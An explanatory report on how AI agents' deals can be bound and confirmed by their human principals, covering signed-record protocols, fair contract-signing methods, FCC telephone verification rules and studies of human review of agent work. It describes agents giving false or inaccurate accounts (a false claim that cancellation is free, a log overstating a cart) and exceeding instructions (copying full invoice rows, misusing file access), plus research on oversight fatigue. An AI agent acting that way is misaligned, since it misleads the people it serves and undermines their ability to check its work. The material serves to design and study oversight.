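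The Legal Context Protocol documentation describes roughly this process for a purchase. The buyer's agent downloads the terms, computes their hash and compares it with the published one. A program checks the terms against the buyer's own rules. The seller's proposal repeats the hash, and the agent verifies it again before accepting. The seller's receipt also contains the hash, and the agent keeps the receipt and the terms. If Ana were a hire company and changed her cancellation terms in July, Ben could use these records to show which version applied to his hire in June.

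Legal Context Protocol's *Level 3* explains that only the buyer signs, and that the seller is held to the terms through the hash it advertised at the time of the transaction. This is weaker than the van record, which Ana's side also signs. The Internet-Draft *Verifiable Data Access Contract (VDAC)*, a proposal for agents that collect data from websites, does require both the publisher and the agent to sign. The specification says it "defines mechanism, not content", so the parties still have to settle what their terms mean.

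The LCP documentation is mostly careful about what its record proves. Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix E* says that a hash shows what the terms were but not that anyone explicitly consented to them, and that a signature doesn't settle every question about an agent's authority. The appendix leaves open whether an agent can understand terms at all and relies instead on the integrity of the record. The Level 3 page goes too far in claiming that nobody can repudiate a digital signature on a verified document, since someone who steals Ben's key or an agent that misreads his instructions can also produce a valid signature.

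A buyer also needs to set its own limits before it signs. The Legal Context Protocol (LCP) documentation warns that without them the seller alone controls what the buyer commits to. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*, published in June 2026, says the protocol neither slows nor blocks a deal, although PYMNTS, a payments news site, reported that LCP halts high-value or unfamiliar purchases until a person signs off. The Level 3 page recommends human review above a set amount, but the buyer's own software has to arrange it, so Ben should not expect LCP to stop a $480 hire.

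### Talea: connecting a signature to money and rooms

A signed record is more useful if each side has also checked that it can keep its promise. In *From Conversations to Commitments*, Eberhardt and Habiba (2026) of IBM explore how to do this with a design called Talea. Their example is an airline that needs 300 hotel rooms after a flight disruption, and they list six requirements for a record that several organisations can rely on. They compare these requirements with the AT Protocol, which Talea uses to store its signed records and which also underlies the social network Bluesky.

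| Requirement | In the hotel example | What the AT Protocol leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable identity | The airline can check which account signed an offer | Whether that account may commit the hotel |
| Shared, attributable record | Each request, offer and decision has a known author | Whether the decision is valid, and how long anyone keeps it |
| Published formats | Everyone uses the same fields, including an auditor who joins later | What the fields mean commercially |
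| Binding to exact content | An acceptance identifies one version of one offer | Whether that version is still available |
| Discovery and changing participants | The airline can find hotels, and new participants can find earlier records | Whether the history is complete and in order |
| Controlled access and release | One hotel can't read another's offer | Almost all of it |

Suppose a hotel offers an airline 120 rooms at 640 UAE dirhams each. The airline proposes 560, and the hotel makes a final offer of 600. Each proposal is a separate record. The airline's acceptance contains the address and hash of the 600-dirham offer, so nobody can attach the acceptance to an earlier offer. If a compliance service approved the offer at 640, that approval doesn't cover the offer at 600.

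In Talea's design, an agent can't sign a commitment by itself. It has to go through a gateway, a program run by its own organisation, which checks the agent's current authority and the available resources. Like AESP, the airline's gateway reserves the money before it commits, here 120 × 600 = 72,000 dirhams, and only if this rule holds:

money already committed + money already reserved + 72,000 ≤ budget

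The hotel's gateway applies a similar rule to rooms:

rooms already allocated + 120 ≤ rooms available

If the rooms are free, the hotel's gateway allocates them and records a confirmation in a single step. Otherwise, it closes the offer. It can't do both for the same version. The confirmation contains the hash of the acceptance, which contains the hash of the offer, so anyone who holds the three records can trace the deal from start to finish.

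Ana's gateway could likewise check her calendar before signing, so that her agent could not promise Ben a van she had withdrawn. Ben could then learn more about her agent's authority from a signature, as long as he trusted her gateway. Eberhardt and Habiba acknowledge that an organisation that controls its own gateway can still sign false statements or refuse to carry out the deal.

In this design, if a message is lost and no confirmation arrives by the deadline, the airline can't tell whether the hotel has closed the offer or already allocated the rooms. It therefore keeps the 72,000 dirhams reserved until it learns the hotel's decision, and the money could stay blocked indefinitely if the airline never finds out.

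#### Three hotels that must not see each other's offers

The airline still needs 180 rooms. A second hotel offers 100 at 580 dirhams each, and a third offers 80 at 650. With the first booking, the total is 182,000 dirhams, which is within the airline's budget of 200,000. The airline needs to see all three offers, but the hotels are competitors. If one of them learned late in the evening that the airline was still 80 rooms short, it could raise its price.

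Confidentiality therefore splits the shared record into three. Each hotel sees only its own exchange with the airline, which ordinary signed messages would also have given it. A private record inside the airline links the three deals. Better software would not change this, because the restriction comes from the hotels' competing interests. Eberhardt and Habiba limit the finding to competitors. A buyer, a supplier and a compliance service working on the same deal might be willing to share everything.

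Prices can also reveal confidential information. The airline may have proposed 560 dirhams to the first hotel because the second was asking 580. Talea's controls can keep the second hotel's offer out of the message, but they can't stop the first hotel from using the proposed price to guess at it. The airline could avoid this by asking for sealed bids under rules announced in advance, but it would then give up bargaining.

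A shared record might still help inside the airline. A week later, an auditor could see why the airline paid different prices without questioning the agent that made the deals. But the airline could get the same evidence from separate records if it also recorded how they were connected. Eberhardt and Habiba measured no benefit from the shared record over separate records with equal controls. They propose an experiment that would give both designs the same agents, reservations and stored evidence, interrupt them at awkward moments, and compare how completely and quickly participants could reconstruct what had happened.

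The researchers tested the reservation rules in a small computer model of two deals. They checked between 448 and 576 possible states in each of three configurations and found no violations. When they removed the budget or room check, the model allowed commitments that the airline or hotel couldn't meet. Releasing the money at the deadline could leave a confirmed booking without funds. These results support reserving resources before signing, which a company can do with any kind of record. But they don't come from real trading, because Talea's gateways exist only as a specification. The part that runs is a trial system, managed by a single operator, that carries agents' conversations and tasks.

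### What a signed record costs

For Ana and Ben, the main work is designing the form. Choosing and defining its fields takes far longer than filling them in. A hire platform can design a form once for thousands of customers, but two strangers without a platform would probably have to borrow one. Eberhardt and Habiba propose that a hotel booking form define units, permitted quantities, cancellation charges, rounding and the most a buyer could owe. They suggest testing it by having two independent programs work out the obligations from the same examples. They point out that earlier standards for business messages did not remove the work of connecting trading partners.

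Both sides need to keep the full text of the signed document, because a hash can confirm that a copy is the right one but can't restore a lost document. They also need evidence of which key belonged to whom on the day of signing, since people and companies replace their keys.

The record also contains private information. Ben's copy shows when he will be away from home, and a company's copy may show what it pays a supplier. Publishing only the hash may not hide this, because someone who knows the form could try likely dates and prices until the hash matches, unless the document also contains a long random number. Anything the parties publish may be impossible to take back. On the AT Protocol, for example, deleting a record does not remove copies others have already received.

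Some terms don't fit into fields. Ana may want the van back "reasonably clean", and a notes field would preserve those words without settling what they mean. She could replace part of the term with something measurable, such as a $50 charge if the van needs washing. Under Talea's rule, the gateway blocks the agent from accepting an offer alone if it contains a charge with no maximum or a term that the form can't interpret.

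## Asking both people to confirm before the deal binds

If the signed record wrongly lists no dogs, someone has to ask Ben in time for him to correct it. A *confirmation* is a principal's explicit yes before a deal binds, and the deal lapses without it.

Project Deal had no confirmation step. If Anthropic had asked both buyer and seller to confirm each of the 186 deals in the real market, its 69 participants would have had 372 requests to answer, or five to six each on average over the week. In one of those requests, the snowboard's buyer would have seen that his agent had agreed to buy a board he already owned.

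### From agreement to a binding deal

With confirmation, the van hire passes through five states.

| State | What has happened | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed | The agents have filled in every field | Either agent can still change a term |
| Frozen | Ordinary code has checked both sides' limits, reserved Ben's $420 and Ana's weekend, and computed the hash; both sides have signed the record | The code sends this version to both principals |
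| Shown | Ben and Ana each see the terms and a deadline on a trusted surface | Each can say yes or no |
| Half confirmed | One of them has said yes | The other answers, or the deadline passes |
| Binding | Both have said yes to the same version before the deadline | Ben pays and Ana hands over the van |

The record needs to state that it binds only once both principals have confirmed it, and give a deadline for confirming. Otherwise, Ana could argue that the two signatures on the frozen record had already made a deal.

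If either person says no, the process ends. The code notifies the other side and releases the money and the weekend. Ben can add a reason, such as "my dog is coming", and the agents can then look for new terms. Any new terms go into a new record with its own deadline.

If either person doesn't answer by the deadline, the deal lapses, whereas in a clearance period it would go through. So Ben can't end up with a van just because he was on a plane when the request came. But a good deal can also lapse because Ana left her phone at home and missed the request.

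If the terms change midway, both people have to answer again, because a yes counts only for the version whose hash it contains. If Ana taps yes on the old version just as the agents replace it, the code must reject her answer and show her the current terms with the changed line marked. Each change requires two more answers, so the agents should finish bargaining before they freeze the record.

### What the screen has to show

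Suppose Ben's agent writes him a summary that lists three nights for $420 with free cancellation, but the record includes a $210 cancellation charge. If Ben approves the deal based on the summary, his key signs the record with the charge. The trusted surface, which runs on ordinary code, should therefore take the record itself rather than the summary, recompute the hash, check the signatures and display the entries from the record's fields.

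Even if the terms are accurate, Ben may overlook "Dogs: 0" because it is one short line among many and he may have given his instructions days ago. The screen should show the terms beside his original request.

| Field | Ben's instructions | Signed record |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | "First weekend in June, Friday to Monday" | Friday 4 June 2027, 16:00, to Monday 7 June 2027, 10:00 |
| Total price | "No more than $450" | $420 |
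| Dogs | "I'm bringing my dog" | 0 |
| Cancellation | None | $210 if Ben cancels before collection |

The two entries for dogs now visibly contradict each other. The cancellation charge also stands out, because Ben never agreed to one and his agent told him cancelling was free.

The instructions column must show Ben's own words, which the software saved when he typed them. If the agent filled in that column from memory, an agent that had lost the detail about the dog would omit it there too. Matching a casual remark to the right field may also require a language model, which could miss the remark. It is safer for Ben to fill in the main fields himself at the start, and for the software to print anything else he wrote in full below the table.

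Ana sees the same record beside her own instructions. She knows the brakes need work, so asking her to confirm stops a hire that her agent no longer had permission to offer. If Ben alone had to confirm, he would approve the hire of a van that Ana had already withdrawn.

These benefits depend on both people reading the screen, and even a careful reader will miss some problems. If the record lists the hire as lasting "until Monday", Ana and Ben may read that differently and both confirm. The similar van at $340 doesn't appear on the screen, and the double charge happens only after the deal binds. If Ben confirms and his agent then falsely tells him that cancelling is free, the screen helps only if he opens the record again before he cancels.

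### Who says yes first

Suppose Ben confirms at nine in the morning and Ana has until nine the next day to do the same. If confirming commits Ben, he can't safely hire another van, and his $420 stays reserved. Meanwhile, Ana can look for someone who will pay more. If she finds a customer at $480, she refuses Ben; otherwise she confirms at the last minute. If she has a 30% chance of finding that customer, the delay is worth 0.3 × $60 = $18 to her on average, while Ben has a 30% chance of losing the van. If Ana has to confirm first, Ben has the same advantage, since he can look for a cheaper van while she keeps the weekend free.

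Micali's *Fair Electronic Exchange with Invisible Trusted Parties* illustrates this problem with a house sale. The seller signs a contract and sends it to a buyer, who doesn't respond. The seller can't safely sell to anyone else, because the buyer might produce his own signature later and claim the house. A clause that voids the contract unless he signs within 24 hours doesn't help, since he can claim that he signed in time and that the seller is pretending not to have received his signature.

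Ana and Ben can't solve this just by reordering their messages. *A Randomized Protocol for Signing Contracts* (Even, Goldreich and Lempel, 1985) reports a proof by Even and Yacobi about exchanges in which a single message takes the recipient from having none of a signature to having all of it. No such exchange can guarantee both that two honest parties end up with each other's signatures and that neither party can get a signature without giving one. Micali explains that because the messages don't arrive simultaneously, one side gets what it wants first and can then stop.

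Even and colleagues avoid the sudden step by releasing the signatures gradually. In their method, each side has a list of secret codes arranged in pairs and tries to learn both codes of at least one of the other's pairs. Each side first receives one code from each of the other's pairs, without the sender learning which one. The two sides then take turns revealing all their codes, one bit at a time. A side that sends false bits risks contradicting a code the other already has. If one side stops late in the process, the other can still work out the rest, but needs about twice as much computing time as the side that stopped.

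This approach assumes that both sides have similar computing power, but Ben's phone has much less than a hire company's data centre. It also makes it harder to tell when a deal exists. If the exchange breaks off, Ana and Ben may not have a deal yet, even though either could compute the missing part.

### Sending both answers to a third party

A third party can collect both answers before it announces a result. Databases do something similar with *two-phase commit*, a procedure for changes that must take effect on several computers or on none, such as a transfer between two accounts. One computer, the coordinator, first asks all the others whether they can make the change, and tells them to go ahead only if they all say yes. For the van, a hire platform could be the coordinator:

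1. The platform sends both sides the hash of the record and the deadline.
2. Each side reserves what it would owe, asks its principal and sends the answer to the platform.
3. If both answers are yes and arrive in time, the platform writes "binding" in its permanent log. Otherwise, it writes "lapsed".
4. The platform tells both sides the result. If one side hears nothing, it asks again and gets the same result.

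The deal becomes binding when the log entry is made. A lost message can delay when Ben or Ana finds out, but it can't give them different results.

In the database version, a computer that has said yes must wait for the result. If the coordinator breaks down, everything the other computers have reserved may stay blocked until it recovers. The same rule would let Ana keep her advantage, because even if the platform didn't tell her that Ben had confirmed, she could hold back her answer until the deadline and keep looking for a better customer. A deal between people works better if either side can withdraw a yes until the platform has both. Ben can then withdraw at noon and take another van. The platform handles messages one at a time, so its log shows whether his withdrawal came before Ana's yes.

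Two-phase commit handles computer failures but not a dishonest coordinator. Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner note that both sides have to trust a third party in this role to act correctly and honestly, so Ana's own booking software would be a poor coordinator.

Micali calls this kind of third party "visible" because it takes part in every deal. It must run day and night, can become a bottleneck, and may be liable if it loses a document, and its users pay for all of this. If Ana and Ben met through a hire platform, the extra step would cost little. Two strangers whose agents found each other directly would first have to agree on a third party.

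Even and colleagues mention a simpler alternative, a "cancellation center". Either side can register a cancellation during a set period, and the signed contract binds only if neither has done so. If the buyer failed to respond, the seller of the house could cancel through the center without arguing about which messages arrived. But she would have to remember to cancel, because the contract would bind her if neither side did.

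### Calling on the third party only in a dispute

An *optimistic* protocol uses the third party only when something goes wrong. In Micali's version for certified email, Alice encrypts her message so that only the third party can open it, and sends it to Bob. Bob returns a signed receipt, and Alice then sends the readable message. If she doesn't, Bob sends the encrypted message and his receipt to the third party, which opens the message for him and forwards the receipt to Alice, so he can't use this route to read the message without giving a receipt.

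In Micali's protocol, Alice could encrypt nonsense and get a receipt for it. For a contract, Ben needs to know that the encrypted message contains Ana's signature. *Optimistic Fair Exchange of Digital Signatures*, by Asokan, Shoup and Waidner, solves this with encryption that lets Ben verify, without opening the message, that the third party could recover the signature. A typical exchange takes a few rounds of messages and a few kilobytes of data. *A fair protocol for signing contracts* also keeps the third party's role small. Its judge rules by a simple computation, without referring to earlier verdicts, and the protocol stays fair even if one side has a much faster computer.

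The protocol by Asokan and colleagues also avoids a fixed deadline. Either side can contact the third party at any point and force a fair end to the exchange. Earlier optimistic protocols used a fixed time limit, which could leave one side waiting if it was too long or let the other side be cheated if it was too short.

However, people use an optimistic protocol to avoid the third party, so they will usually wait a while before they contact it. Chadha, Mitchell and colleagues prove in *Contract Signing, Optimism, and Advantage* that this waiting gives the other side an advantage in any optimistic protocol that is fair and lets both sides avoid an unlimited wait. In their example, a broker offers shares at a set price, receives the buyer's commitment, and delays her last message while she looks for the shares at a lower price. If she finds them, she completes the sale at a profit; otherwise,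 she falsely tells the third party that the buyer never answered, and cancels.

According to Chadha and colleagues, a protocol can at most prevent the broker from proving to anyone else that she has this power. In the van deal, that would stop Ana from showing another customer Ben's commitment to pay $420 as evidence that the van is in demand, though she could still claim to have such a commitment.

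The advantage lasts only as long as the wait, so it makes sense to get both people's answers before starting the final exchange. Ben's yes can stay on his own phone as permission for his software to complete the deal, and he can withdraw it at any time. Ana can take all day to decide, and Ben isn't committed while she does. Once she has also said yes, the two programs exchange signed confirmations within seconds.

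### How long to wait for an answer

Suppose each person has an 80% chance of answering within an hour, independently of the other. Both answer within the hour in 0.80 × 0.80 = 64% of cases, so with a one-hour window, more than a third of deals lapse because someone didn't answer in time. If each person has a 97.5% chance of answering within a day, both do so in 0.975 × 0.975, or about 95% of cases.

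The more people who must approve a deal, the less likely they are to all answer in time. In the Talea example, an airline booked rooms from three hotels. If all four organisations needed a person's approval, and each person answered at these rates, all four would answer within an hour 41% of the time and within a day 90% of the time.

People's delays are often related. If Ana and Ben are both busy at work and free in the evening, they will tend to reply quickly at the same times, and the chance that both confirm within an hour could rise from 64% to as much as 80%. If one is usually asleep while the other is awake, it could fall to 60%. The agents can make a deal more likely to be confirmed by asking beforehand when each principal is free. A one-hour window at seven in the evening may work better than eight hours overnight, and it ties up the money and the van for less time.

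Confirmation also takes attention. If each answer takes two minutes, Ana and Ben together spend four minutes confirming the van hire, which is little for a $420 deal. At that rate, the 372 requests in Project Deal would have taken more than 12 hours, for goods worth about $4,000.

### Third-party verification of telephone sales

American phone companies have used a similar check for decades to stop *slamming*, in which a company takes over a customer's telephone service without permission. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, requires evidence that the customer agreed to the switch. The FCC's *Protecting Consumers from Unauthorized Carrier Changes and Related Unauthorized Charges* (2025), a proposal to simplify its verification rules, lists four accepted forms of evidence. One is third-party verification, a recorded conversation between the customer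 and an independent verifier. A company that sells by phone can instead use a letter of agency, a document authorising the switch, or one of the other two forms.

The verifier has to use the same language as the sales call and can't promote the company's services. The phone company must keep the recording for at least two years.

Customers could still misunderstand the question. Some companies had described the switch ambiguously, so in 2008 the FCC required verifiers to state explicitly that the customer was authorising a change of company, not an upgrade or a combined bill. Recordings weren't always enough to prove consent either. When four customers complained between 2015 and 2018 that a company had switched them without permission, the company responded with recordings of their verifications. The FCC reviewed the recordings and found that the company had broken the slamming rules.

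A customer may also understand the question but have false information from the sales call. In one case cited in the FCC's 2025 proposal, a caller told a customer that her phone company, Verizon, had gone out of business, so she could honestly tell a verifier that she wanted to switch. The FCC's *Protecting Consumers From Unauthorized Carrier Changes and Related Unauthorized Charges* (2018) therefore established that a valid-looking verification does not make up for a misleading sales call. The company has to rebut a customer's credible complaint because it has the scripts and any recordings.

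In the same order, the FCC found that some companies had used verification to fake customers' consent. It kept the method because it saw too little evidence to abolish something so widely used, but it imposed a five-year ban on its use by companies penalised for such abuse.

It is hard to tell how many unauthorised switches the verifiers prevented. The FCC handled 20,154 slamming complaints in 1998. In 2025, it had received none by July that met the rules' definition of slamming. But the problem arose when people bought local and long-distance service separately, and far fewer do so now. The rules also don't cover internet calling, and most of the recent complaints about unauthorised switches involved internet or mobile services. The 2025 proposal would drop the detailed verification rules, partly because they may make switching annoying, and let companies design their own reasonable procedures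 for checking consent.

Unlike a verifier who only asks whether Ben agrees, his screen shows him the actual terms, so it would expose the false claim about cancellation. But if his agent has told him no other van is free that weekend, he may confirm at $420 while the $340 van is still available. To trace such a mistake afterwards, he would need a saved copy of what his agent told him as well as the signed record.

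The FCC used to require a separate authorisation for each telephone service in a bundle. It dropped this rule in 2018 because it saw little benefit in asking customers about categories they might not recognise. For the van, one approval of the whole record is probably better than six separate ones, provided that Ben understands each field.

### Systems that ask only the buyer

Payment systems for agents are designed mainly around the buyer's consent. *AP2's Life of a Transaction*, which uses some terms that predate version 0.2, describes a purchase with the buyer present. The merchant signs the final cart, which commits it to supplying the goods. The buyer then sees the signed cart and approves it. The card issuer, the merchant or another company involved can demand an extra security check, which the buyer must complete on a trusted surface. No step requires a person on the merchant's side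 to confirm.

This suits a shop with forty identical tents at a fixed price. The shop chose its terms when it listed the tents, and it loses little if one buyer hesitates. But Ana has only one van, and her signed offer would give Ben time to look elsewhere. Her software should ask her before it signs, and the offer should expire soon after.

If the buyer is absent, AP2 lets the agent approve a purchase within limits the buyer has already signed, so the purchase may go through without either side asking a person about the final terms. A merchant that isn't sure it can meet the request can ask the buyer to return and choose from a set of final options or give more detail. Wang's AESP sends approval requests only to the person who pays.

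AP2 supports purchases with the buyer present or absent, so a shopping agent that uses it might buy without asking first. Ben should find the setting that controls this and test it with a cheap order. Ana has to check separately whether the booking software on her side will ask her first.

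## How well people check what they are asked to confirm

Ben's screen can show "Dogs: 0" beside his own words about bringing a dog, but he still has to notice the contradiction. Most research on whether people notice such errors concerns coding and web tasks, where one person reviews one agent's work. None of the studies below had two people confirm a deal between their agents. They show how reviewers go wrong, but Ana and Ben could make mistakes at quite different rates from the people studied.

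### Small errors in finished work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants gave tasks to Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and lists every step it takes. They could edit its plan, watch it work and take over the browser.

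One task was to work out how much a family would save on four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes. Of 12 completed attempts, 10 ended with a wrong answer. The most common cause, in six attempts, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of them worked out the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website but decided to trust it anyway.

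Ordering a pizza was easier, and only one of nine attempts went wrong. The agent logged that it had put three items in the cart, and the participant believed the log, but the cart held only two. Checking the cart would have revealed the error.

The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. People recognised 39% of the wrong answers as wrong when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each design was tested with different tasks, which may explain part of the gap. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by saying that the agent had approached the task reasonably.

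For the third study, the researchers built that list into the step-by-step log, with links to the evidence for each item. Twelve new participants correctly judged 35 of 48 answers with the old display and 37 of 48 with the new one, which is no meaningful improvement. With the new display, they took an average of 230 seconds when they found an error, compared with 271 with the old one. When they missed an error, they were more confident that they were right with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. All these differences are rough estimates because the study had so few participants.

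The new display also repeated the agent's mistakes. If the agent wrongly logged a requirement as met, the display gave it a green tick. Ben's screen would have the same weakness if his agent filled it in, which is another reason to build it from the signed record and his own saved words.

### Confidence is a poor sign of a good check

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed an automatic test in two, and passed the test but had a hidden fault in the other two. The researchers warned everyone in the instructions that the test covered only basic functions.

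Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults for which the researchers had a result. For 34 of the 43 faults they didn't fix, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Participants did some checking beyond the required test in 65 of the 71 cases, but many of the checks could not have revealed the fault. In one task, code meant to total a club member's charges ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again didn't reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund did, because the total should have been zero. In 23 cases, participants made only general checks, such as asking the agent to look over its own work. In 35 cases, they produced evidence that revealed the fault, but in five of those they didn't see what it meant.

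For Ben, rereading the whole record is a general check, while looking for the answer to "Can my dog come?" is closer to the refund test. Checking well also takes longer. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

Knowing the subject seemed to help more than having experience with AI agents, which made no measurable difference. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults and beginners fixed 17%, though these groups had only seven and six people. Someone who has hired vans before may therefore judge Ana's terms better than someone who uses a shopping agent every day.

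People also did better in the second half of the session, after seeing how their first three solutions had turned out. They fixed 51% of the hidden faults, up from 28%. Practice may account for some of this improvement, but a company could still try showing its reviewers which errors they had let through.

### Why attention falls

People who have to approve one request after another may stop paying close attention to what they are approving, a problem called *approval fatigue*. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) draw on decades of research into automation in their position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, and argue that agents make approval fatigue worse by producing more material than a person can review.

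#### Many harmless requests

When an AI repeatedly does well, people have a reason to stop checking its work. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One had checked an AI system's work closely at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. Another became careful again only after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

Such care may not last long. In the programming experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had visibly failed its test, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between that failure and the hidden fault. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is suggestive at best, but Ben might likewise relax after a single deal with nothing wrong in it.

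Some people stop reviewing altogether. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files, and judged that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, the agent's actions were approved automatically, without anyone looking at the request. In 31, the request didn't make clear what would happen, and some cases had both problems. The collection includes security flaws that had not yet harmed anyone. It also depends on what people chose to report, so it can't show how often approval fails.

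Counting how often users say yes wouldn't show how well they check either, because most requests may deserve a yes. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference. If Ben has approved five cancellation charges in a row, his software shouldn't conclude that he doesn't mind them.

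Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, used a simulation to work out what fatigue could do to safety. It involved no human reviewers. Turan assumed that a reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first *C* requests and then gets worse by two percentage points with each further one:

reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (requests so far − *C*), but never below 0.2

If *C* is 25, the reviewer has a 60% chance of catching a dangerous action at the 45th request. Turan applied this to 125 actions by a coding agent, most of them deliberately hard to judge. When the reviewer saw all 125, 57% of the dangerous actions got through, compared with 42% when a language model passed on only the 64% it judged riskiest. The 42% includes dangerous actions that never reached the reviewer.

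As Turan acknowledges, the benefit of asking less follows directly from the assumption that people tire in this way. The exact percentages are therefore weak evidence about real reviewers, and nobody has yet fitted such a curve to data from people who approve agents' actions. The simulation does illustrate how an extra request can do harm by using up attention that a later request may need.

#### Text that hides the consequence

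A person can read a request carefully and still not learn what it will do. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a short command that runs a setup script. It looks routine, but a user who approves it also approves whatever code the script contains.

Sometimes the problem lies in a step before the one the user is asked to confirm. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. The agent copies the full invoice rows into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name is ordinary, so the user has no reason to refuse unless the request shows how the agent made the file.

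"Accept Ana's offer of $420?" is the same kind of request. It is accurate but leaves out the dog, the return time and the cancellation charge.

#### A recommendation that comes first

Mitchell and colleagues describe two biases that affect reviewers. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Anchoring makes people more likely to agree with a decision they see before they have formed their own. If Ben's screen opens with "I found the perfect van for your weekend", he reads the terms below with an answer already in mind. The screen should therefore show the terms and his instructions first, then either show the agent's opinion or omit it.

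Web pages can also push people towards a choice. Hossain and colleagues cite *Dark patterns meet GUI agents*, a 2026 study by Tang and colleagues, in which human oversight helped people avoid manipulative pages but narrowed their attention and increased their mental effort.

### Testing the remedies

#### Fewer requests

Ben could get fewer requests by setting rules in advance, but this may not protect him better. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested such rules with 113 people without a professional background in software. Each person supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action. In the second group, a language model reviewed each action. People in the third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of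 four categories of action, such as spending money and deleting things.

The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9. But the third group blocked fewer of the unwanted actions than the group that had to approve every action, by about 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). It also blocked fewer than the language model did. The rules did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time people spent setting them.

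People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions. They approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through in this group. Yan compared three complete designs, so the experiment can't explain why people with rules approved more. Eighteen requests may also be too few for approval fatigue to set in.

Ben's $450 cap limits his spending only if the program blocks a $480 deal. If the program asks for his confirmation instead, as AESP does when a payment fails one of its checks, he is again relying on his own attention. He should have the program ask for confirmation only on deals slightly over the cap that he would seriously consider, and block any other deal over the cap.

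Another way to ask users for fewer confirmations is to hold changes back so they can review them together. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate until the user accepts them. On 112 routine tasks, it took less of the user's time, and the agent still succeeded in 99% of cases. Confirming a deal once, after the agents finish bargaining, works similarly.

#### Showing the instructions and stating the consequence

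Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, 20 per screen. Each volunteer decided whether to approve 12 requests involving email, documents and purchasing, half of which would have broken the user's original instructions.

| What the screen showed | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
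| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The third screen added the instructions and the log together, so the experiment can't show how much the instructions alone helped. The result still supports showing Ben's instructions, in his own words, beside the log.

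The benefit of stating the consequence is less certain. After adjusting for differences between tasks, Hossain and colleagues estimated that stating it reduced forbidden approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ranges from a reduction of about 20 points to an increase of about four. When the problem depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 forbidden requests with either screen.

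The fuller screens also seem to have made people refuse more of the legitimate requests, which matters because most real requests are legitimate. Suppose only 10 requests in 1,000 are forbidden and people behave as they did in the experiment. Compared with the short description, the best screen would stop about three more forbidden requests, but people would also refuse about 58 more legitimate ones. In practice, people who seldom saw a forbidden request would probably grow less suspicious and refuse fewer requests of both kinds. A mistaken refusal does Ben little harm if his agent can return to Ana with a question, but a lot if the van goes to someone else.

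A statement of consequences for the van might be "Your dog cannot travel in this van" or "If you cancel before collection, you will owe Ana $210". Ordinary code can produce these by filling in a template from the signed record. Someone has to test the templates, because a wrong plain-English sentence could mislead Ben more than a bare "0" would. Hossain and colleagues warn that people may come to rely on the statement, so each statement should link to the field it came from.

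Salerno and colleagues also recommend telling users whether they can undo an action, and letting them refuse either that one action or the whole approach. Both changes suit deals as well as coding tasks. With the second change, Ben could choose between "not on these terms", which sends his agent back to Ana, and "not this van", which sends it to look elsewhere.

#### Entering a key term

Ben could type in one important term, such as the return time, instead of only tapping yes. None of these studies tested this, so the case for it rests on reasoning. If the record is already on the screen, Ben can copy "10:00" from it without considering whether that time suits him, so his entry would show only that he found the time in the record.

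It would be better to ask him before he sees the record, so that the record can't influence his answer. If he types 18:00 and the record has 10:00, ordinary code can stop and show him the difference, and he doesn't have to spot it himself.

Asking both people to type a term could reveal a difference that neither would find by reading. If the record says only "until Monday" and both have to type an hour, Ana enters 10:00 and Ben enters 18:00. Answering takes a few seconds, but the question covers only one term, and someone has to choose the right one in advance. If the software asked for every term, Ben would fill in the whole form himself and have less reason to use an agent.

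### What an attentive reader can see

Even a perfect reader can find only the errors that the screen makes visible before the deal binds.

| Failure | Can the reader see it in time? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Lost instruction | Ben can, if he stated the wish | "Dogs: 0" contradicts his saved words |
| Exceeded authority | Ben can | $480 appears beside "No more than $450" |
| False report | Ben can, if his agent has already made the false claim | The record lists the $210 charge |
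| Unauthorised counterparty | Ana can, but Ben can't | Only Ana knows that she has withdrawn the van |
| Mismatched terms | Only if the screen makes both readings explicit | "Until Monday" looks right to both of them |
| Missing agreement | No | The screen can't show that a later message will get lost |
| Faulty execution | No | The second charge comes after the deal binds |
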